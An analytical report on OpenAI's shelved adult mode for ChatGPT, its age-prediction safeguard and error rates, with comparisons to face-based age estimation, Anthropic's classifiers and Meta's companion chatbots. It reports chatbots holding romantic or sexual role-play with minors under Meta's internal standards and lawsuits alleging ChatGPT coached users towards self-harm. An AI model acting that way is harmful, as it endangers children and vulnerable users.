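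Altman tried to calm the reaction the next day. In a post that TechSpot reproduces, he wrote that he had meant erotica as one example of giving adults more freedom. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the policy to age ratings for films and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also promised that ChatGPT would still respond differently to users in a mental-health crisis. The policy had a commercial motive as well. The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue.

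OpenAI was still building age prediction when Altman set the December date. He could not have known how accurate it would be by then. The company went on to change the date three times in less than six months:

| When | Planned launch of adult mode | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 | It could now relax most restrictions safely |
| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Age prediction had to prove effective first |
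| Early March 2026 | No date | Other work mattered to more users, but adult mode was still coming |
| Late March 2026 | On hold indefinitely | It wanted long-term research before deciding |

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, gave the new date in December, according to LexisNexis. That month Altman declared a "code red", which AInauten's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot ‘indefinitely’* describes as a shift of attention to the company's core products. Nothing published shows that this order caused the delay, though it could easily have delayed a side project. The condition OpenAI attached to the new date concerned age prediction.

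On 18 December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

### How age prediction works

OpenAI began the global rollout on 20 January 2026. The company describes the system in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and in a help page that it has since updated, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. It works as follows:

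1. The system collects signals about an account. In January OpenAI listed how long the account had existed, the times of day when the user was active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page now also mentions the general topics that the user talks about.
2. A model uses these signals to estimate whether the user is under 18. It can overrule the date of birth that the user gave when signing up.
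3. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teen protections. It does the same when the model is not confident or has too little information.
4. An adult whom the system has moved to the teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.
5. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

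The prediction can change until a user verifies their age, so an account may move to the teen version even after months on the adult version. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt to verify. The user can ignore the prompt and continue with the teen protections.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the image. An adult who wants to correct a wrong age prediction still has to give a selfie or document to another company. In his September essay, Altman called identity checks a privacy compromise for adults, but a worthwhile one.

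The rule for uncertain cases is meant to reduce the number of minors treated as adults (false negatives), but it increases the number of adults treated as minors (false positives). It only helps when the model's confidence is low. If a 16-year-old uses ChatGPT at the same hours and for the same purposes as an adult, the model may classify them as an adult with high confidence, and the teenager gets the adult version. OpenAI has not said what confidence level it requires before treating someone as an adult, and neither document gives an error rate.

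The appeal process also finds few minors whom ChatGPT has misclassified as adults. An adult misclassified as a minor gets an email and can correct the mistake by verifying their age, but a minor misclassified as an adult gets no such notice, and ChatGPT does not offer the "Verify age" option to accounts that it already considers adult. To find these minors, OpenAI has to improve the model or learn users' ages in some other way.

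OpenAI planned to bring age prediction to the European Union some weeks later than elsewhere because of "regional requirements" that it did not specify. Privacy law is probably part of the reason, since the system profiles people by their behaviour. EU law lets people object to some kinds of profiling, and OpenAI's help page gives an address for objecting to age prediction. The rules also differ within Europe; in Italy, for example, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document.

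### Who objected to adult mode

When OpenAI briefed the well-being council on adult mode in January 2026, its members objected unanimously. According to the Journal's account, which The Decoder and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relay, the members thought that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way past the age check. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

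OpenAI researchers who had studied unhealthy attachment to chatbots also warned that sexual content could intensify the feelings some people have for an AI companion, according to passages from the Journal quoted in *OpenAI Executive Who Opposed ‘Adult Mode’ Fired for Sexual Discrimination* (Stephens, 2026). Staff raised concerns about compulsive use, users moving towards ever more extreme material, and chats replacing real relationships. These warnings come from unnamed sources, and the accounts give no figures for how often such harms occur.

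Some staff questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's stated mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. The former employee who told the Financial Times that AI should not replace friends or family was a senior staff member who left over the issue, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". These investors had seen what the damage could look like in the scandal over sexual images made with Grok.

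### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister is the best-known employee who objected. As vice president of product policy, she led the team that writes the rules for using OpenAI's products and helps design how to enforce them. She joined from Meta in mid-2024. According to people who spoke to the Journal, she was one of several hires from Meta who hoped to change technology companies from the inside.

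Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. The Journal's sources say she also thought that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content did not work well enough and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers. Both concerns were about safeguards, and OpenAI could in principle have tested them.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Journal reported the dismissal in February, and the two sides gave conflicting accounts:

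- OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, as The Currency records. It told the Journal that she had made valuable contributions and denied that it had dismissed her over any concern she had voiced there.
- Beiermeister told the Journal: "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false."

Their published statements do not describe the alleged conduct. Outsiders do not know who investigated it, what evidence OpenAI had, or whether the people who decided to dismiss her had heard her objections to adult mode. The accounts mention that she spoke to colleagues, but not whether she made a formal complaint.

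Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, suggests another explanation. Beiermeister started a mentoring programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025, and Landymore hints that the company or her accuser treated this as discrimination against men. He offers no evidence beyond the programme's existence and the political climate in the United States.

OpenAI dismissed a critic of adult mode shortly before the planned launch. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but an unrelated complaint could also have led to her dismissal then. Later reports of errors in age prediction support her view that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers out, but they are not evidence of why she was dismissed.

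### From postponement to shelving

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". People familiar with the discussions gave the Journal further reasons, which NDTV summarises as internal caution and unsolved technical problems.

By then OpenAI had narrowed its plans for adult mode to erotic text, with no erotic images, voice or video. A spokesperson described the planned content as smut rather than pornography. Leaving out images would have prevented fake nude pictures of real people, but it would have done less to prevent emotional dependence, which users can develop through text alone.

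On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also internally discussed scrapping it altogether. OpenAI confirmed the hold but told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

### Which reasons the evidence supports

Press accounts attribute the decision to errors in age prediction, trouble filtering content, possible harm to adults and a change in business priorities.

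The Journal reported that ChatGPT's age prediction system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, which at ChatGPT's scale meant millions of teenagers. The Financial Times put the error rate above 10 per cent. OpenAI did not dispute the figures, but said that its system met industry standards and that no such system is infallible. The Next Web interprets the figure as one in ten of all users, but most ChatGPT users are adults, so the error rate across all users is a poor guide to the rate among minors.

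The effect of these errors would have depended on whether every user had to verify their age before using adult mode, which the reports leave unclear. Altman had promised erotica to verified adults, and The Decoder notes that ChatGPT's app code referred to planned age verification for the feature. If everyone had to show a face or a document first, a teenager whom the model mistook for an adult would still have had to pass that check. The Next Web, however, writes that OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of strict identity checks. A 12 per cent error rate would have opened adult mode to millions of minors only in that case.

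OpenAI also struggled to control what the models wrote. It had trained them to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to undo that training reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Journal separately reported that OpenAI had trouble allowing erotica while blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people but described much the same problem. Better age prediction would not have solved it, because adults would have received the prohibited content too.

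One reason OpenAI gave publicly was harm to adults. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". OpenAI was admitting that it did not know the effects, and had not concluded that erotica is harmful. The evidence was already lacking before March. The council had raised the risk of dependence in January, and OpenAI had carried on for about two months.

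OpenAI also said that it wanted to concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants and drop what it called "side quests". In the same week it announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator, although nobody had accused Sora of encouraging emotional dependence, which was a concern with adult mode. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but this is its own interpretation.

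The technical problems best explain the delays, because OpenAI had made the launch depend on age prediction and had solved neither that nor the filtering. They do not explain why the company stopped planning a launch. In early March, OpenAI already knew about these problems and the council's objection but still said that adult mode was coming. Later that month, it cut back several projects at once. OpenAI has not published its deliberations, but the order of events suggests that it made the final decision because of business priorities, and that the unsolved problems made adult mode an easy project to drop.

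OpenAI never said how accurate age prediction had to be before it would release adult mode, so outsiders cannot tell whether the accuracy requirement held the feature back or OpenAI would have dropped it anyway.

As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had revived adult mode. In September, A Crítica described the idea as still under study, but ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica. In November, OpenAI's help page described age prediction only as a way to decide who gets the teen version.

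### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched that version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. It is the default for every user whom OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes the main changes:

- ChatGPT applies tighter limits to content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and dangerous activities, and to explicit sexual or graphic material.
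- It guides students towards a solution instead of writing the answer for them. Parents or teenagers can choose "Study Hours", when this way of working is on by default.
- OpenAI extended parental alerts to eating disorders. The alerts contain limited information, and parents still cannot read the conversations.
- ChatGPT must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

The last rule addresses the emotional dependence that the council had warned about, though only for minors. Elgan argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. Altman's principle of treating adults like adults suggests the reply that a restriction suitable for a 13-year-old may be unreasonable for a 40-year-old. That reply is stronger for sexual content, which many adults want, than for a chatbot's claims to have feelings.

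One day after the launch, Tangermann (2026) concluded from first impressions, in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, that the new version was unlikely to improve matters much. A systematic test followed in October.

The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the new version extensively and found that protections OpenAI had promised did not work as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported failures in five key areas. The group had been less critical in 2025, when it advised OpenAI on the parental controls and one of its directors called them a good starting point.

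Parental alerts also often failed when testers held worrying conversations about self-harm, depression or eating disorders. Parents received them after a long delay or not at all, according to CHIP's Polish report *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026). The system may not detect the danger, or reviewers may judge it less serious or take too long. Human review reduces false alarms but adds time, and in 2025 OpenAI had said that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. Tests like these can show that alerts fail, but not how often they fail for real teenagers, whose conversations differ from the testers' prompts.

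OpenAI announced more restrictions in November. ChatGPT would give fewer details about weapons and mass attacks, and could end a conversation if the user kept returning to violence. OpenAI could temporarily suspend the accounts of users who did this repeatedly, and planned to tell the parents if the user was a minor.

A CHIP article describes these measures as an attempt to repair the company's image after the Common Sense Media tests. Legal pressure is at least as plausible a motive. The Indian Express reported that the attorneys general of eight US states had sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The new notices to parents also address a different danger from the one in the tests, because they concern teenagers whom OpenAI suspends over violent conversations, while the missing alerts concerned teenagers who might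 hurt themselves.

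## Why can a slow rollout make a safeguard more accurate?

OpenAI had said that adult mode would wait until age prediction proved effective. Such a delay improves the safeguard only if the company uses it to find out whom the model misjudges, and then retrains the model or changes what ChatGPT does with its estimates. A staged rollout helps because it exposes the safeguard to people and habits that were missing from the test data. When age prediction went live in January 2026, OpenAI said that deployment would help it learn which signals improve accuracy, and that it would keep refining the model.

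### Two errors and one threshold

An age-prediction system's false negative rate is the share of minors it treats as adults, and its false positive rate is the share of adults it treats as minors. A single accuracy figure for all users can hide a bad result for one group. If nine in ten users are adults, a system that classifies everyone as an adult is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every minor.

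Models of this kind usually produce a score, such as a probability of 0.3 that the user is under 18. The company applies the teen protections when the score reaches a set level, called the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this user would keep the adult version of ChatGPT, and with a threshold of 0.2 the user would get the teen version. Lowering the threshold gives the teen version to more of the minors who behave like adults, but also to more of the adults who behave like teenagers. OpenAI's rule of applying the teen protections when the model is unsure works like a low threshold.

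A company can change the threshold in minutes, but this doesn't make the model better at telling minors from adults. To lower both error rates at once, engineers need more informative signals or better training data. A company that says it has halved the number of minors it misses should therefore also report how the number of adults it mistakes for minors has changed.

### What a 12 per cent error rate means for ChatGPT

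The 12 per cent error rate reported by the Wall Street Journal applied "at one stage during testing", according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. The article also cites internal estimates that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the 12 per cent is a share of minors, the system would miss about 12 million of them.

NDTV gives no false positive rate, so suppose that ChatGPT has 1 billion adult users and the system wrongly restricts 5 per cent of them. Suppose also that a stricter threshold would halve the false negative rate to 6 per cent but double the false positive rate to 10 per cent. The last column shows a hypothetical better model that misses fewer minors without restricting more adults.

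| | Reported 12%, assumed 5% | Stricter threshold (assumed 6% and 10%) | Better model (assumed 6% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors missed | 12 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Minors caught | 88 million | 94 million | 94 million |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 50 million | 100 million | 50 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 36% | 52% | 35% |

The last row shows restricted adults as a share of everyone the system flags. In the first column, this is 50 million out of 138 million. The share is high even though the false positive rate is low, because the example has ten times as many adults as minors.

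The stricter threshold catches 6 million more minors and restricts 50 million more adults, or about eight adults for each additional minor. Whether that is justified depends on the feature. An adult loses little by temporarily losing access to violent role play, while a 13-year-old who reaches erotica may be harmed. If the restriction interrupts people's work, the company may choose a less strict threshold.

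### What a company learns as the rollout widens

Even a stage of a ChatGPT rollout that covers only one per cent of the 1.1 billion users in the example includes 11 million accounts. About a million of these belong to minors, but it is difficult to find out how old the users really are.

To measure the false negative rate, a company needs a group of minors whose ages it knows from a source other than the model. It runs the model on their accounts and counts the mistakes. For a random sample of n minors and a true error rate p, the measured rate will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true rate in about 95 per cent of samples. If p is 12 per cent and the company wants a margin of one percentage point either way, it needs a sample of about 4,000. With a sample of 400, the margin would be about three points.

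Comparing two versions of a model also takes thousands of cases. The company needs about 3,800 minors in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 12 to 10 per cent. It needs about 40,000 in total to measure the rate in each of ten countries to within one percentage point.

These formulas apply only to random samples, and a random sample of minors whose ages are known is hard to get. The easiest minors to find are teenagers who gave their true date of birth. The model should do well on them, because they did not try to pass as adults and stated age is one of its signals. It may do much worse on teenagers who lied. Adding more honest teenagers to the sample would not correct this bias.

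The true error rate may be above zero even if a test finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Zero errors in 300 trials is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, testers would need about 300,000 conversations without one.

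Each wider stage of a rollout includes more unusual users. A teacher who spends the evening asking about homework may look like a pupil, and a 17-year-old with a full-time job may look like an adult. A test set might contain three such people, too few for engineers to see a pattern or for the model to learn one.

Countries differ in ways that affect both the signals and the results. OpenAI's model uses the times of day when a person is active, and school hours vary between countries. It also uses the topics a person talks about, so it has to work in many languages. Even if the error rates were identical in two countries, the results could differ because one might have a smaller share of minors among its users. With the 12 and 5 per cent rates from the example, about three in every four flagged accounts would belong to adults in a country with one minor for every 50 adults. Complaints from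 that country might make the model look broken there even though it was working as it did elsewhere.

Some errors appear only over time, as users or their habits change and a model trained on last year's data becomes less accurate. Engineers call this drift. For example, being online at eleven on a weekday morning suggests an adult during the school term, but not in the holidays. Users also get older. If the 100 million minors were spread evenly across ages 13 to 17, about 20 million would turn 18 within a year. If the model had missed 12 per cent of them and kept its old estimates, it would go on restricting the other 17.6 million or so as minors. OpenAI lets its predictions change, so it can correct such cases.

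Users also adapt to the safeguard. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, expects teenagers to try to get around age prediction, for example with a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) compares this with the workarounds people found when the chat service Discord tried to introduce age checks. Engineers can study a workaround once people start using it, and a slow rollout gives them time to respond before it becomes widely known.

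Teenagers have more reason to look for a workaround when it gets them something they want. After January 2026, passing as an adult on ChatGPT loosened limits on some content but did not give access to erotica. The error rate measured in those months could therefore have been lower than it would be with adult mode. A company that releases the safeguard first still has to measure its error rate again when it releases the feature, preferably to a small group.

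### Appeals reveal only one kind of error

The number of appeals is a misleading measure of progress because missed minors do not appeal. Suppose that one in five restricted adults appeals. In the example, OpenAI would then receive 20 million appeals with the stricter threshold and 10 million with the looser one. Loosening the threshold would halve the number of appeals but double the number of missed minors, from 6 million to 12 million.

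Retraining the model on appeals can make it miss more minors. Successful appeals give the company examples of verified adults who were misclassified as minors, but it gets no similar examples of minors who were misclassified as adults. If many of the appeals come from young adults who ask for help with coursework, the model learns that adults also make such requests, and it may then miss more 17-year-olds who make them.

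Each successful appeal confirms a false positive, so appeals give the company a minimum count of such errors. The true number is higher because some wrongly restricted adults will not go through the age check.

To count the minors it has missed, a company has to look among the accounts it treats as adult. It could ask a random sample of those users to verify their age, but the minors in the sample would be the most likely to refuse. Parental controls can also reveal false negatives, when a parent links the account of a teenager whom the model had classed as an adult. But few families would provide such cases. Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

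A company can combine these sources and weight them to resemble its users as a whole. The result will still depend on a guess about the teenagers who appear in none of the sources.

### Independent tests of age estimation

The best independent measurements are of a related technology, software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated such software continuously since 2023. Developers anywhere in the world can each submit a new version every four months, so versions can be compared over time.

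NIST calls it a "false positive" when the software judges someone underage to be old enough. For a safeguard meant to catch minors, the same error is a false negative because it misses a minor.

One of its tests, Challenge 25, imitates a shop that asks for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than 25. The dangerous error is judging someone of about 17 to be 25 or older. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported the first results in 2024. On good-quality photographs from applications, the software made this error for 4.7 to 35.3 per cent of people, depending on the developer. Officers at border crossings took webcam pictures that were small and often badly lit, and on these even the best program made the error for 13 per cent of people.

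Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by 15 May 2026 the lowest Challenge 25 rate was 1.7 per cent, give or take one point. The figure appears to be for the application photographs. If so, the lowest rate had fallen by almost two-thirds in two years. The improvement came from developers building new programs, because a program submitted in 2024 would still make the same mistakes on the same pictures.

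The newer programs still make more errors for some groups than for others. One from Entrust wrongly classed 6 per cent of females and 12.8 per cent of males as too young. Both results were among the best NIST had recorded.

Teenagers' ages are harder to estimate than the Challenge 25 results suggest, because that test leaves a gap of about eight years between the person's true age and the age limit. In the first round, the average error for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that a later version by the British company Yoti reduced it to 1.88 years, which is still almost as large as the difference between a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old.

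The Australian government funded a broader trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. A British testing organisation ran it and published the results for faces in Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). In one test, six suppliers' systems had to decide whether people were at least 16:

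| True age | Wrongly let through | Wrongly turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | |
| 13 | 38% | |
| 14 | 59% | |
| 15 | 73% | |
| 16 | | 14% |
| 17 | | 9% |
| 18 | | 2% |

The testers had already left out two suppliers whose systems did consistently badly. The text of their report gives lower figures than its table for the 16- and 17-year-olds turned away, at 8.5 and 2.6 per cent.

Errors are most common close to the age limit, so the overall error rate depends on the ages of the people tested. The same software would do much worse in a test with many 15-year-olds than in one with many children under 13. Similarly, ChatGPT's reported 12 per cent error rate could combine a low rate for 13-year-olds with a high one for 17-year-olds, and a company might reasonably care more about the younger group.

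The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that nobody should expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit. It recommends a buffer, which in effect means two thresholds. A service for adults might admit people whose estimated age is 21 or more, refuse those below 15, and ask everyone in between for another check, such as an identity document. The service would then mistakenly admit fewer minors and refuse fewer adults, but it would have to check more people's documents.

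The trial also found an average error of 3.01 years for people with the darkest skin and 2.55 years for those with the lightest. The testers judged the difference acceptable under a rule that allows gaps of up to about a fifth. They had more than 10,000 samples for the lightest group but only about 2,300 for the darkest, and too few First Nations participants to draw firm conclusions about them.

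The Australian government presented the trial as proof that age checks are practical and effective. Electronic Frontiers Australia disagrees, and says in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* that the evidence contradicted some of the project's earlier claims. The organisation's chair had resigned from the advisory board over the trial's preliminary report. The results in the table support the critics, at least for an age limit of 16, because a system that lets through a quarter of children under 13 needs a second check.

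None of these figures applies directly to ChatGPT, which predicts age from behaviour. The Australian trial also covered this kind of system, which it called "age inference", but did not measure its accuracy. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) is based on document reviews and interviews with suppliers, and lists accuracy "as claimed". The testers considered inference less reliable for adolescents, who have few public or financial records and less distinct habits online. One supplier's system used email addresses and login patterns. Its results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered near the age limit of 18, and the services that used it typically discarded these results and used a face check instead.

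OpenAI has said that its age prediction meets industry standards. Neither NIST nor the Australian trial provides a measured standard for behaviour-based systems that an outsider could use to check this claim.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Later versions of a second safeguard, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, also made fewer errors, and more data on their error rates is public. The classifiers block answers about weapons of mass destruction, and a false positive is a harmless request that they refuse.

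Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 version on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's website. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. With so few refusals, chance alone could have moved the result by almost 0.2 points in either direction.

The successor's 0.05 per cent, from its month of silent running, looks like a nearly eightfold improvement, but the two figures come from different samples and different measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contains a closer comparison of four designs:

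| Design | Queries refused on real traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier for everything and a larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A check of the model's internal activity, with a separate classifier for suspicious cases | 0.050% | 3.5 |

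On these figures, refusals fell by about a third between the first design and the last, and the compute required fell by more than 96 per cent. Anthropic achieved most of the compute saving by running the more demanding classifier only when a lighter check had found something suspicious, which in the last design happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The last design refuses slightly more than the two before it, so the errors did not fall at every step. The refusal rates also include requests that the classifiers were right to refuse, so the rate at which they refused harmless requests may be lower.

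The same paper shows why engineers need real traffic. The engineers had set the first two classifier designs to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073 per cent and the other 0.038 per cent, almost a twofold difference. The designs protected different Claude models in the paper's other tests, which may explain part of the gap if they also did so here.

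Anthropic measured the new classifier's refusals by running it silently, but the improvements came from redesigning the classifier. Running the 2025 version unchanged for another year would have given Anthropic a more precise estimate of its errors without reducing them.

### What more time cannot fix

Some people on either side of an age limit behave the same way. A student uses ChatGPT much the same way a week before her 18th birthday as a week after it, so no amount of data about her habits will reveal the date. The model needs a different kind of information. NIST tested this with software that estimates age from faces, by giving it an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age at the time. The average error of Idemia's program fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years, and that of Neurotechnology's fell from 5.49 to 3.63. For ChatGPT, the equivalent would be a verified age or a statement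 from a parent, both of which require the user to give up some privacy.

More data will not settle where to put the threshold either. A company can learn from the data that catching one more minor means restricting eight more adults, but someone still has to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable. If the company has not set a target, its engineers can keep improving the model without knowing when it is ready.

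An accurate safeguard can still fail to help. Golin told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried its alerts to parents with a smaller group first, and measured whether they improved teenagers' lives as well as whether they flagged the right conversations. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports alerts about eating disorders because treatment often works best when the family takes part, but she acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. OpenAI would have to follow families over time to learn how often alerts reach such parents, because a false alarm rate does not measure that.

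Outsiders cannot judge whether age prediction has improved, because OpenAI has not released its error rates. When ChatGPT for Teens came out in August 2026, Torney complained to Engadget that there was no published data on "the false-positive and false-negative rates". In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate version for minors but asked for evidence that its protections work. Common Sense Media's tests can find failures but cannot measure how many teenage users the system misses, because only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT users.

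To answer Torney, OpenAI would have to publish both error rates for the same version and threshold, preferably by age and country, and explain how it found users of known age. Both rates are needed because OpenAI could lower the false negative rate just by restricting more adults. The 12 per cent figure comes from a March 2026 press report about an unspecified stage of testing, so it cannot show whether public use since January has made the system more accurate.

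## What happened when chatbots and image tools came out before their safeguards?

While OpenAI held back adult mode, mistakes by its age predictor could not give teenagers access to it. Meta, xAI and the chatbot company Character.AI released sensitive features before restricting them. Meta let teenagers have romantic conversations with chatbots, xAI let users of the social network X undress people in photographs, and Character.AI let minors talk without limits to invented characters.

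### What Meta's safety staff said

Meta released its AI companions, which are chatbots with personalities, in early 2024. Users design many of them. More is known about the internal debate at Meta than at the other two companies because New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over child safety and obtained employees' messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a court filing that quotes these messages and became public on 26 January 2026.

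Some of the staff's objections concerned adult users. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that let adults create romantic companions under the age of 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because it sexualised minors.

Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, worried in an email that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the company's AI companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" and expected a public backlash.

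The filing also contains second-hand accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted:

- In a message from February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg thought Meta should block sexually explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers. He also thought adults should not be able to have romances with characters under 18.
- According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to let adults have racier conversations, and to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship".
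- In March, two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the managers of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentions work on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The statement about parental controls is especially indirect because it is one employee's account of what managers said he had decided. New Mexico also chose which messages to cite, and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking". Stone said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to prevent adults from creating underage romantic partners.

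Both sides can be partly right, because the messages distinguish explicit conversations from romantic ones. Zuckerberg could have ruled out explicit conversations for younger teenagers while Meta kept building romantic chatbots for them. Banning explicit language would not fully address Clegg's worry, because teenagers can become attached to a chatbot that never uses it.

The parental control was the easiest of these safeguards to build. It only had to turn a chatbot off, while an age predictor or content classifier makes mistakes that engineers have to measure. It would have protected only the teenagers whose parents used it, but Meta could have had it ready at launch.

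### Written rules that allowed romance with children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Under the standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and praise a child's attractiveness, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example of an acceptable reply was addressed to an eight-year-old. The Office of Senator Markey pointed out in a letter to Meta that the company does not officially admit children of that age.

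A rule like this makes the safeguards that depend on it ineffective. Suppose engineers had built a classifier to block unacceptable replies and tested it against the standards. Letting through a romantic reply to a 14-year-old would have counted as correct, and the error rate could have been close to zero. Measuring the classifier more carefully or releasing it more slowly would not have revealed the problem.

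Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the passages were mistakes and contradicted the company's actual policies, which prohibited sexualised content about children and sexual role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

It is more likely that Meta deliberately allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, at least for a time, than that reviewers missed a few bad examples. The document listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, and the March 2024 messages refer to romantic chatbots for minors as a project that people were working on. An error is still possible in a document of that length.

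Meta also had policies that failed in practice. Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed in February 2024 that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and chatbots that would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. These reports show that such conversations were possible, but not how many teenagers had them.

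### Meta withdraws the characters from teenagers

After the August report, Meta said it would stop its chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers. In October it announced the kind of control that staff had reportedly asked for in 2024. Parents would be able to see and manage how their teenagers used AI characters, according to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025).

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters before these controls were ready. On 23 January 2026 it added a note to its October post saying that it would block teenagers everywhere from the characters "in the coming weeks". Adults kept their access, and teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that the block also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction classed as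 minors.

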